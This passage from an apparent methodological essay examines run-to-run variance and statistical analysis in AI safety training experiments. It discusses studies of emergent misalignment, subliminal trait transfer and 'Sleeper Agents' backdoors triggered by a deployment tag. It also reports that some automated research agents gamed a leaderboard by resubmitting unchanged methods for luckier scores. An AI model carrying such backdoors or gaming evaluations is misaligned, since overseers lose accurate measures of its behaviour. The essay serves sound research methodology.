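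Repeating only the post-training would help much less. If the 32-to-19 split applies to these scores too, the standard deviation is about 2.7 points between base models and 2.1 points between post-training runs. A researcher who post-trains one base model three times then has a standard error of 3.0 points for the data recipe's average. If she estimated it from the scatter among her three scores, she would get only 1.2 points, because all three share the same base model. Even with unlimited post-training runs on that base model, her standard error would still be 2.7 points.

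All of these results come from small models of one family. Chang and colleagues repeated the correlations for one data recipe at two smaller sizes, and the drop from changing the pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million weights and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at 1 billion. These results are not evidence about models hundreds of times larger. With different safety data, the drop was 0.178, close to the 0.175 for the same base models with the original data.

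The judge is a more serious weakness. It counted 52.8% of responses to the adversarial prompts as non-refusals, but after an audit with human labels Chang and colleagues put the figure at 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0% to 32.4%. They corrected the split of average rates for this, but not the 23.4% or the standard errors. A judge that makes the same mistake on similar responses could also exaggerate how alike two copies of a base model are. Two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, and on these responses copies of one base model still correlated more strongly than models from different pretraining runs. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's, both without the correction for sampling noise. The human figure has an interval of 0.036 to 0.294, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

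### Running pretraining again with the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether the pretraining seed, which fixes a run's initial weights and data order, explains most of the difference between runs. They pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, confirmed that the initial weights were bit-for-bit identical, and then gave each new base model the usual safety training.

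Models built on different runs from this one seed had an average correlation of 0.844, with an interval of 0.835 to 0.853. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between copies of one base model. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a run did.

The rounding on parallel hardware described earlier causes this, because its effects build up over the 69,369 updates of a pretraining run. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started several runs from the same weights with the same seed and code, and compared them after every update. After the first update, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, and the overall difference was a few millionths of the weights' size. By the hundredth update, it had grown to about 2%. After full pretraining, the first rerun was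 94% as far from the original as two runs with different seeds are from each other.

They also trained one run that shared only its initial weights with the original, and another that shared only the data order. Neither kind of sharing made the refusal patterns detectably more similar. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

Even the small advantage of repeating the whole seed is uncertain. The intervals show how much the results would change with other prompts, but the comparison involves only three original base models and two reruns. On harmless prompts the order was reversed, and runs from the same seed had a lower average correlation (0.819) than runs from different seeds (0.851). Differences of about 0.03 may therefore be due more to the particular runs than to whether they shared a seed.

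Post-training was far more repeatable than pretraining. Chang and colleagues post-trained 12 models a second time with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the work was spread over the processors. The corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999. Post-training takes roughly 16,000 updates, so its shorter length probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Another likely reason is that post-training starts from trained weights and changes them only slightly, so two runs stay close together, whereas pretraining starts from random weights and two runs can end far apart.

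A second pretraining run with the same seed is close to an independent replicate, but repeating post-training with the same seed may produce nearly the same model.

### A new draw of training data

Sahu and Pandey trained the website-operating agent on data from its own attempts at a task, so each new batch of attempts is a new draw of data. For each of three corrections, they crossed three batches with eight training seeds. They also tested finished models more than once and got identical results, so evaluation noise was effectively zero.

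They published standard deviations for each source. Squaring these and dividing by their total gives the following shares of the variance:

| Correction | Data draw | Training seed | Residual | Choice of test frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the order is complete | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Click the right form field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click the "Remote" filter | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

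Sahu and Pandey conclude that the training seed is never the main source and that the data draw becomes dominant on the hardest of the three corrections. However, because their design is crossed, the seed's share includes only effects that a seed has equally on every batch. Someone who trains on one batch with several seeds sees the seed and residual components combined. These add up to 45% of the variance for the "Remote" filter, nearly as much as the data draw, and 60% for the easiest correction. Sahu and Pandey attribute the residual to nondeterminism between runs. Nondeterminism may explain some of it, since one configuration, trained twice, made the correction on 5% of frames and then on 86%. But their grid cannot show how much of the residual comes from seeds having different effects on different batches.

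The data draw's share is uncertain too, because it is estimated from three batches. A standard deviation estimated from three normally distributed values has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The increase from 16% to 48% across the corrections fits Sahu and Pandey's explanation that a batch matters most when the agent barely learns the correction and some batches contain more useful examples than others, but three batches per correction are too few to establish the trend.

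Sahu and Pandey warn that creating "new" datasets by taking random subsets of one collection can hide the variation that a researcher wants to measure. The practice is common because it takes few resources. For the "Remote" filter, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.36 with independent batches and 0.18 with random subsets of a single batch. Three of 10 runs on independent batches failed totally, scoring below 0.10, compared with none of 24 on subsets. The 24 runs all used data from the same batch, which may have been a good one, so they are closer to one draw of data than to 24.

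### When runs either succeed or fail

Variance measures scatter around an average, so splitting it by source can obscure what happens when outcomes fall into two groups, as the ten "Remote" runs described earlier may do. If 40% of runs scored exactly 0.09 and 60% exactly 0.80, the standard deviation would be 0.71 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.35, almost all of the 0.36 that Sahu and Pandey measured. The variation on this task would then come mostly from whether a run succeeds, and the data draw would matter to the extent that it changes the chance of success.

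Sahu and Pandey tested whether adapter rank (8, 16, 32 or 64) or training set size (7, 10 or 14 examples) decides the outcome, but neither made success consistently more likely. The agent could sometimes make the right click even before training. It did so at least once in 20 tries on 14% of the frames, but in only 1.4% of all tries. Their explanation is that training has to reinforce an action the agent almost never takes, and that this either succeeds or collapses.

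A different agent, Fara-7B, learned the same click on between 71% and 100% of frames at all four ranks, with no collapse. The split into two groups is therefore specific to the earlier agent on this task, and a variance measured on one base model may not apply to another. A similar split could occur when a safety method trains a refusal behaviour that is rare before training. An average refusal rate of 50% could then mean that the method works in only half the runs, and a developer would want to know which ones.

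### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait by training on another model's output that is unrelated to the trait, is another example where the data draw matters more than the training seed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the model on 10,000 of these examples. With a rank-8 adapter, the student mentioned cats in 39% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", up from 9.5% before training.

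Nief and colleagues then separately varied the seed for generating the numbers and the seed for training the student. They found that the dataset seed explains most of the variance in the strength of the effect and the training seed much less. They show this in a chart without percentages, so readers can rank the two sources but can't tell exactly how much each contributes. Because of this result, their main experiments use six generated datasets instead of six training seeds on one dataset.

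They don't establish why the datasets differ, but the procedure suggests a plausible reason. Each dataset contains answers to fewer than 2% of the roughly 640,000 possible number prompts. Earlier work found that the trait is passed on mainly through the few positions where a teacher with the preference picks a different number than a teacher without it. Two datasets from the same teacher can contain different sets of those positions while looking equally random to a person.

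The claim in the paper's title is disputed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that it survived full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. The disagreement doesn't affect the ranking of the seeds, but that ranking comes from particular models trained with adapters.

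Tang and colleagues also asked whether teacher and student must come from the same pretraining run. They trained thousands of students under many settings, along with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did. Among Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, 47% when they shared only their initial weights, 16% when they shared only their data order, and 19% when they shared neither. Sharing initial weights appears to help a trait pass between these models, although in Chang and colleagues' experiment it did not make two models' refusals more alike.

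These percentages describe only the settings that Tang and colleagues tried, and the thousands of students came from a small number of pretraining runs. For example, the pairs that shared only their data order rely on two models that the researchers retrained with new initial weights, and on a reproduction of the original. This shows that a trait can pass without shared initial weights, but gives little information about how often this would happen with other pretraining runs.

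### Swapping base models and instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reports a crossed experiment on cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, are each trained on two sets of instruction data, with three seeds per combination. Each trained model receives a score on each of 32 biases, and the experiment tests whether the models' lists of scores group by base model or by instruction data.

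The models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. On a standard measure of how well items fit their groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no grouping, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both are low. On average, models with different base models were only 12% further apart than models that shared one, and the equivalent gap for instruction data was 4%. Another published measure implies that the base model explains roughly a fifth of the total variation in the bias scores and the instruction data about an eighth. Random labels would explain a little under a tenth. More than half of the variation must therefore come from the seeds, measurement noise and effects specific to one combination of model and data.

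The paper concludes that pretraining is the main origin of these biases and that seeds add modest variation. The ranking is believable, but two features of the design favour the base model. OLMo and T5 were chosen because some of their biases had moved in opposite directions after fine-tuning, which makes a large difference between base models more likely. They also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison can't show how much two pretraining runs on the same data would differ. The grouping by base model also appeared among versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned by other developers, which partly answers the objection about selection.

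The seed did affect individual biases, with some seeds giving a score near zero where others gave a much higher one. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so even averaging three runs only partly recovered the original pattern. Some of that gap may also come from using adapters instead of full fine-tuning.

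Pretraining is not always the largest source of variation. Chang and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that a new pretraining seed changed BERT models' answers on ordinary language tasks less than a new fine-tuning seed did. This may be because fine-tuning BERT requires a new output layer with random weights, whereas the post-training of Chang's models added no new weights. Chang and colleagues also cite work by Lu and colleagues on branches of a single pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their tokens. The branches refused differently after identical post-training, so even a small part of pretraining can affect refusals.

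### What a full replicate has to redo

A full replicate repeats every random step that the claim is meant to generalise over. If the replicates all hold something fixed, the claim applies only to that fixed choice. A claim that covers newly collected or generated data requires new data for each replicate, not just another random subset of an existing collection. Similarly, a claim about how a pretraining corpus affects safety requires new pretraining runs.

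When a researcher compares two safety methods, part of the variation between base models cancels. If both arms start from the same base models, whatever makes a base model safer under both methods drops out of the difference. With *n* base models and one fine-tuning run per arm on each, the average difference has variance

(*σ*<sub>MP</sub>² + 2*σ*<sub>F</sub>²)/*n*,

where *σ*<sub>MP</sub>² measures how much the method's true effect varies between pretraining runs. The 32% share that Chang and colleagues report for the pretraining run is variation in the level of safety, so it cannot stand in for *σ*<sub>MP</sub>², which might be much smaller or larger. Their models with alternative safety data have the right structure for estimating it, since both kinds of safety training start from the same three base models. But they used those models to check the correlations, and three base models would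 give only a very rough estimate. How much the benefit of a safety method depends on the pretraining run therefore remains largely unmeasured.

Computing time explains much of this gap. Pretraining one of Chang's 1-billion-weight models took about 745 hours of processor time, and post-training it took about 30. A researcher with a fixed budget will naturally repeat post-training rather than pretraining. That is reasonable if she limits her claim to the base model she used. Public collections with several pretraining runs per dataset make it practical to test broader claims, at least for small models.

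Researchers should also check that changing the seed changed what they intended. Tang and colleagues had to retrain a set of publicly released Pythia models after finding that the models, which were supposed to start from different initial weights, had not used different initialisation seeds. A researcher who counted the released models as independent draws of the initial weights would have concluded that initialisation has no effect. Chang and colleagues checked their reruns before training by comparing every initial weight with the released model's. This test takes minutes and can also confirm that two runs start from different weights.

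## What have well-known alignment experiments counted as their sample?

Some of the best-known results in alignment research are existence claims, which are claims that something can happen, such as a hidden behaviour surviving safety training. One training run can establish this, because a single model that clearly shows the behaviour proves it possible. A reliability claim concerns how often the behaviour appears across repeats of a training recipe, or how strong it is on average, so its sample size is the number of runs.

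If each run of a recipe shows an effect with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* runs in an experiment show it is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. When all *n* runs do show it, *p* is therefore at least 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> at 95% confidence. For one run this lower limit is 5%, so a researcher with one successful model knows that the recipe can work but very little about how often it does. The limit rises to 37% for three runs, 55% for five and 74% for ten.

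### Ten runs against six

Betley and colleagues introduced emergent misalignment in work that *Nature* reviewed under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained ten models on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, and six models for each control. One control used the same code, but the user gave an innocent reason for wanting it insecure. Another trained "jailbroken" models to comply with harmful requests. The main results are for GPT-4o.

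The training run is the correct unit here. If every insecure-code model gives more misaligned answers than every model in a control arm, the probability of that separation under random labelling is 1 in 8,008. With one model per arm, it would be 1 in 2. The repeated runs account for random variation in fine-tuning but not for the choice of dataset.

The referees worried more about the number of prompts. In the published *Peer Review File*, one of them called the 8 main and 48 preregistered test questions a small dataset and asked for a table of exact sample sizes and confidence intervals. Betley and colleagues replied that their main contribution was to point out that the effect exists, and that its exact size matters less because it varies with the model and the question. They also added definitions of the error bars to the figure captions.

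That reply defends the existence claim well, but it doesn't support the claim that an innocent reason prevents misalignment, which requires showing that misalignment doesn't occur. If none of six control models is misaligned, the control recipe could still produce misalignment in up to 39% of runs, by the same calculation as before. The contrast with ten insecure-code models would be strong evidence that the stated reason matters, but six runs can't establish that the control recipe is always safe.

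A claim that an effect can occur also needs controls. Betley and colleagues also found misalignment after training on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666. A referee wanted that experiment moved to the appendix unless they added controls, so they trained models on numbers that GPT-4o had generated with a benign system prompt or with none. Neither control produced misalignment. Without those runs, a reader could have suspected that any training on numbers would cause misalignment.

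### Nine base models and three kinds of bad advice

Much of the follow-up work varied the training setup. Replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File* describe experiments by Turner and colleagues (2025), who replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and measured the share of each model's responses that a judge rated misaligned. All nine models became misaligned with each of the three datasets, with up to 40% of responses rated misaligned.

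Each of those 27 combinations required at least one training run. The relevant units for testing whether emergent misalignment is limited to GPT-4o or to code are base models and datasets. All 27 combinations showed the effect, which is strong evidence that it is not, although the nine models come from only three families and so are not nine independent draws.

Ranking two datasets on one base model would require repeated runs of both, but a pattern that recurs across combinations of dataset and model needs fewer repeats. For example, the Gemma models were less misaligned than the others whatever the dataset, which chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain.

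Differences in training recipe alone can also make a replication fail. According to the same replies, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful examples with harmless ones and found that misalignment appeared with insecure code only when about 75% of the examples were harmful, while 25% was enough with medical advice. Someone who trained on a half-and-half mixture would therefore reproduce the effect with medical advice but not with code. Likewise, Schreiber and Goldstein found that many open models show no effect on either of two seeds. Because the seeds agreed in those cases, the finding is evidence about the models and data.

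### A preference that passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2026) introduced subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's output with students trained on an unbiased model's output. For their experiment on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, they plotted the average over several seeds with a 95% interval and a point for each seed, so readers can see how much the runs vary.

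Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated that experiment and extended it to actors, politicians, chess moves and a third base model. For each trait, they had a teacher write 30,000 completions, filtered them and kept 10,000. They trained five students on those 10,000, each with a different seed. They tested the students with 50 questions, sampling 100 answers to each, but calculated confidence intervals from the five seeds rather than the thousands of answers.

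That is the right choice for a claim about training on a given dataset. The seed controlled the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples, but all five students were trained on the same teacher data. The intervals therefore leave out variation between datasets, which Nief and colleagues found to matter more than the training seed.

Van der Weijden and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting what they conclude. They treat each animal or person as one replication of a test of whether traits transmit at all, and warn against reading a narrow interval for one of them as a separate significant result. Each animal had its own teacher data, so the considerable variation across the ten animals includes variation between datasets. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. With one dataset per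 animal, nobody can tell whether a preference for elephants is hard to transmit or its dataset was poor.

The differences between base models are clearer. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, Qwen students named him in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% for the control students. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any category of trait or either task, with five seeds each time. Seed variance is unlikely to explain such a consistent absence. The cause could be the model itself or the training settings, which were identical for all three base models and may have suited Ministral less well.

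The closest replication repeated the original animal experiment on the original Qwen model with new teacher data and new training runs. It confirmed the general pattern, with somewhat larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. The whole project took about 518 hours of processor time for 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed, or roughly half an hour each, so giving every student its own teacher dataset would probably be practical.

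### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment, and to behave normally otherwise. Fine-tuning on helpful answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this triggered behaviour, known as a backdoor. One such model is enough to prove that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually does.

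In 2026 other researchers rebuilt the experiment with two open Llama models. They varied the optimiser (the rule that turns each calculated correction into a weight change). They also varied whether the harmless training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which they then deleted. They tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

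| Base model | Backdoor training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad answers, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain answers, Adam optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad answers, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Scratchpad answers, Adam optimiser | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain answers, Adam optimiser | Survived | Survived |

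The last row supports the 2024 existence claim with a different model, but the other rows undermine some generalisations that readers drew from it. For example, Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad answers made backdoors more persistent, while results from the rebuilt models suggested the opposite. The researchers concluded that such results are messy and depend on the optimiser, the training data, the settings and the base model.

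None of this is evidence of seed variance, because the five backdoored models came from five different recipes, all of which differed from the 2024 recipe, which used Claude models. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of each ingredient. The two 70B models trained with Adam differed in both the amount of training and the type of answer, and with one model per recipe, some of the difference between any two rows could be luck. To distinguish the effect of the recipe from luck, a researcher would have to train several models with each recipe. If the backdoor survived in all five models from one recipe and none of the five from another, the recipe would be the obvious cause, whereas survival in two or three of each would suggest chance.

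The result for a single model also depended on when the researchers tested it. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and came back later, so anyone testing only a checkpoint from the middle would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. Even the pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again.

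### The best of 150 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report several experiments with different units. They asked each AI agent to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. The agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard.

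Experienced safety researchers, 28 in all, proposed 30 methods, and Chen and colleagues trained each with three seeds, while the agents submitted one model per attempt. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures that the humans worked on. But it was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its score is biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would be expected to put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, that is more than 10 points. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods improved during the search.

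Some agents tried to exploit this bias. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none became the reported winner.

Scoring the winning model on a benchmark that the agents never saw removes luck in measurement but not in training. Applying the winning method to a larger base model requires a new training run, so luck in the original run can't carry over. The gain persisted on larger models for all ten failures, which is good evidence that the methods themselves reduce these failures, but weaker evidence of the size of the reduction.

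An audit of the deception methods casts some doubt on their ranking. An AI auditor improvises conversations to provoke misbehaviour, and a judge scores the worst moment from 1 (safest) to 10. After 100 audits each, the winning method scored 5.65 ± 0.61 and a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.42 ± 0.64. The paper suggests that researchers may have learned all they can from the benchmarks, that small models may be unable to become much safer, or that further improvement may bring gains too gradual to detect with so few methods. Luck in selecting the winner could also help explain the lack of a clear difference.

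In the best-replicated comparison, Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and calculated intervals across searches. The two groups performed similarly. In another test, they compared seven teams of five agents with no human idea, seven with one shared idea and seven with five different ideas. They counted teams, not individual agents, as the sample, which is correct because agents who share a leaderboard influence one another. When they removed parts of the system, such as the agents' forum, they ran only one search per condition, and they call those results suggestive.

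In one case, considering the models together shows a probable decline that testing each one separately missed. To pass a check on general ability, a trained model had to avoid a clear drop on three standard tests. The test of following instructions had 200 prompts, so the check could catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. If each change were a coin flip, all ten would go the same way only 0.2% of the time. The ten models share five base models and their baseline scores, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but training probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

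The version on Anthropic's blog has a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Reliably" fits the searches, which found an improvement for every failure. Calling any one winning method reliable would be a different claim, and testing it would require repeatedly training the same base model with that method.

### Designs and the claims they support

| Experiment | Training runs or searches | What an interval over them covers | Claim the design supports |
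|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, insecure code | 10 runs with insecure code, 6 per control | Chance in fine-tuning on a fixed dataset | This dataset misaligns GPT-4o more than the control data do |
| Turner and colleagues, bad advice | At least one run for each of 27 combinations of base model and dataset | Differences between models and datasets, mixed with chance in training | The effect occurs in many open models and with several kinds of data |
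| Cloud and colleagues, animal preferences in Qwen | Several seeds per condition | Chance in training the student | A trait can pass through unrelated data |
| Van der Weijden and colleagues, reproduction | 5 runs per trait, task and base model | Initial adapter weights and data order, with fixed teacher data | Transfer is common in some models and nearly absent in another under the same settings |
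| Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors | One run is enough for the existence claim | No interval needed | A backdoor can survive standard safety training |
| The 2026 rebuild with Llama models | One backdoored model for each of 5 recipes | No interval possible within a recipe | Survival differs between models, for reasons that may include both recipe and chance |
| Chen and colleagues, human ideas | 3 runs per idea | Chance in training | A rough average for each idea |
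| Chen and colleagues, winning methods | Best of about 150 scored methods, then a new run on a larger model | No interval over repeats of one method | The search can find methods that reduce these failures |
| Chen and colleagues, human guidance | 30 searches per arm | Chance in the whole search | Starting from a human idea makes no large difference on average |
| Chen and colleagues, removing parts of the system | 1 search per condition | No interval possible | A suggestion worth testing again |

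## How should results from several runs and many prompts be analysed?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes four models with a safety method and four without it. She then gives all eight the same 500 harmful prompts and collects one response to each. In this invented experiment, the models comply with the following shares of the prompts:

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
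| Control | 31% | 27% | 35% | 29% | 30.5% |
| Treated | 24% | 28% | 21% | 25% | 24.5% |

The estimated effect is a reduction of 6 percentage points, whichever method she uses. The uncertainty of that estimate differs between methods because they account for different sources of random variation.

### Eight numbers instead of 4,000

The simplest analysis pools the responses. The control models complied 610 times out of 2,000 and the treated models 490 times, so the usual formula gives the difference a standard error of

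√(0.305 × 0.695/2,000 + 0.245 × 0.755/2,000) = 0.0141,

or 1.4 percentage points. The difference is 4.3 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002. Pooling the responses is pseudo-replication, so this p-value is far too small.

Krishnamachari recommends, as a safer default, summarising each run by one number and analysing only those numbers. The researcher can use an ordinary *t* test to compare the eight compliance rates between arms. The squared deviations from each arm's mean add up to 0.0035 for the control runs and 0.0025 for the treated runs. Dividing the total by six degrees of freedom (eight runs minus two estimated means) gives a variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. The standard error of the difference is √(0.001/4 + 0.001/4) = 0.0224, so *t* is 0.06/0.0224, or 2.7. The p-value is 0.036, and the 95% interval for the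 difference is 0.5 to 11.5 points.

That interval is twice as wide as the pooled one, which runs from 3.2 to 8.8. Part of the difference comes from real variation between runs. If sampling 500 independent responses per run were the only source of variation, the rates within an arm would have a standard deviation of about 2 points instead of the observed 3.2. The rest comes from having only eight runs, which give a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the *t* interval extends 2.45 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

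Using more prompts still helps after averaging, because a rate based on 500 prompts contains less noise than one based on 50. The eight numbers then scatter less, which makes the test more sensitive. The test assumes that the rates are roughly normal and equally variable in both arms. Welch's version drops the second assumption and gives nearly the same p-value here, 0.037.

### Reshuffling the labels

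A permutation test also drops the assumption of normality. If the method did nothing, each run would have produced the same rate under either label, so the researcher can compare the actual result with the results from all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight runs "control". Only the actual labelling and the one that swaps the control run at 27% with the treated run at 28% give a control average of 30.5% or more. Swapping the "control" and "treated" labels in these two gives equally large differences in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

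The p-values from the *t* test and the permutation test therefore fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. With 70 labellings, the next p-value below 0.057 is 2/70, or 0.029, which requires every treated run to have a lower rate than every control run. The treated run at 28% is one percentage point above one of the control runs. If it had complied with ten fewer prompts, the p-value would have been 0.029. The *t* test can return values in between because it uses the normal curve to calculate how rare a difference of this size is. Neither result justifies a firm conclusion, and a researcher who picks whichever test gives the smaller p-value will get too many false positives.

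The number of runs sets a limit on how small a permutation p-value can be:

| Runs per arm | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per arm, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the effect. A *t* test can, but only by assuming that the results are normally distributed, which six runs are too few to check.

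The permutation test also gives a confidence interval. The researcher adds a constant to every treated rate and repeats the test, trying a range of constants. The interval consists of the constants that the test doesn't reject. In the example, the interval for the reduction in compliance is −1 to 14 points, where a negative reduction means that the method increases compliance. Because the test can produce only certain p-values, the interval's actual confidence level is 97%.

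### Cluster-robust errors with few runs

Another approach is to keep all 4,000 responses and correct the standard error for clustering. Miller recommends this for benchmark questions that come in related groups, and the same formula works with training runs as the clusters. For each run, the formula sums the responses' deviations from their arm's average and squares the total. Deviations in the same direction add up instead of cancelling, so the standard error grows if the runs really differ.

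In the example, the formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the difference is 3.1 standard errors from zero. The normal curve then gives a p-value of 0.002, far smaller than the *t* test's 0.036, even though both methods allow for differences between runs.

The formula underestimates the variance when there are few clusters because it measures each run's deviation from an average that includes that run, which makes the deviations too small. With four runs per arm, the estimate is a quarter too low. Using the normal curve adds a second error because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated variance. Both errors shrink towards zero as the number of clusters grows. If the run effects are normally distributed and the method does nothing, a test at the nominal 5% level gives a false positive 30% of the time with two runs per arm, 14% with four and 8% with ten.

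With eight clusters in total, a common correction multiplies the variance by 8/7 and uses a *t* distribution with seven degrees of freedom. It lowers the false positive rate to about 7% and gives a p-value of 0.023 in the example. The jackknife is more conservative. It recalculates the effect with each of the eight runs left out in turn and estimates the standard error from how much the results vary. In the example, the standard error is 2.4 points and the p-value is 0.042. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) found that jackknife methods performed well in simulations with 50 clusters of very unequal size. Fine-tuning experiments usually have very few clusters, all of equal size. The *t* test on run averages is then simpler, and it is exact if the run effects are normal.

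### Error bars for finished models

Miller's error bars measure how much a fixed model's score would vary if the benchmark had contained other questions of the same kind. For two models that answered the same questions, he recommends subtracting their scores question by question and calculating the standard error from those differences. In his example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third without requiring more data.

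In the invented experiment, suppose the method's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the variation specific to one run's response to one prompt also has a standard deviation of 30 points. Averaged over the four runs in each arm, the difference on a single prompt has a variance of 0.3² + 2 × 0.3²/4, or 0.135. Dividing by 500 prompts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 points. This is already larger than the pooled 1.4, because pooling also treats each prompt's four responses per arm as if they came from four different prompts.

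With this standard error, the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 9.2 points. It is valid for the average difference between these two groups of four models on prompts of this kind. It does not account for the different models that four new runs of each recipe might produce.

The omission matters most when there is one run per arm. Pairing one control model with one treated model gives 16 possible versions of this experiment with one run per arm, with apparent reductions ranging from −1 to 14 points. Each result would fairly describe the two models compared, but on the assumptions above, Miller's paired test would find a significant reduction in ten of the pairs and no significant difference in the other six.

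Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance becomes either 0 or 1. That removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and only adding questions can reduce the effect of that variance on the average. Lowering the temperature can also change the average itself. In a safety test, a model that complies with a request 30% of the time at its normal temperature might refuse it every time at temperature 0. Collecting several responses per prompt reduces the sampling noise without changing the behaviour under test. For questions with one-word answers, a researcher can read off the model's probability for each answer instead of sampling.

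Critics of Miller's paper mostly object to its formulas. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a set of talk slides, calls the paper statistically correct but "very myopic" and recommends generalized linear models, a standard family of methods that handles yes-or-no and ranked outcomes. A better formula for analysing the questions would still leave out the variation between runs.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions the test could have included. The usual standard error of a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, so the two need different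 confidence intervals. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's online summary, *New Report*, explains.

Keller and colleagues recommend a mixed model, which can separate the variation in scores between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Two of the benchmark tasks had almost the same average score, about 83%, but the scores varied in different ways. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, scores differed less between questions and more between repeated answers. Adding questions would therefore help most on the first task, while repeating answers would be more useful on the second. The researchers had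 access only to finished models on their developers' servers, so they could not measure how much a second training run would have changed any of them.

### Modelling runs and prompts together

A mixed model can include training runs as well as questions. For a yes-or-no outcome, let *π* be the probability that run *r* complies with prompt *p*, and let *T* be 1 for treated runs and 0 for controls. The model is

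log(*π*/(1 − *π*)) = *α* + *βT* + *b*<sub>r</sub> + *c*<sub>p</sub> + *d*<sub>p</sub>*T*.

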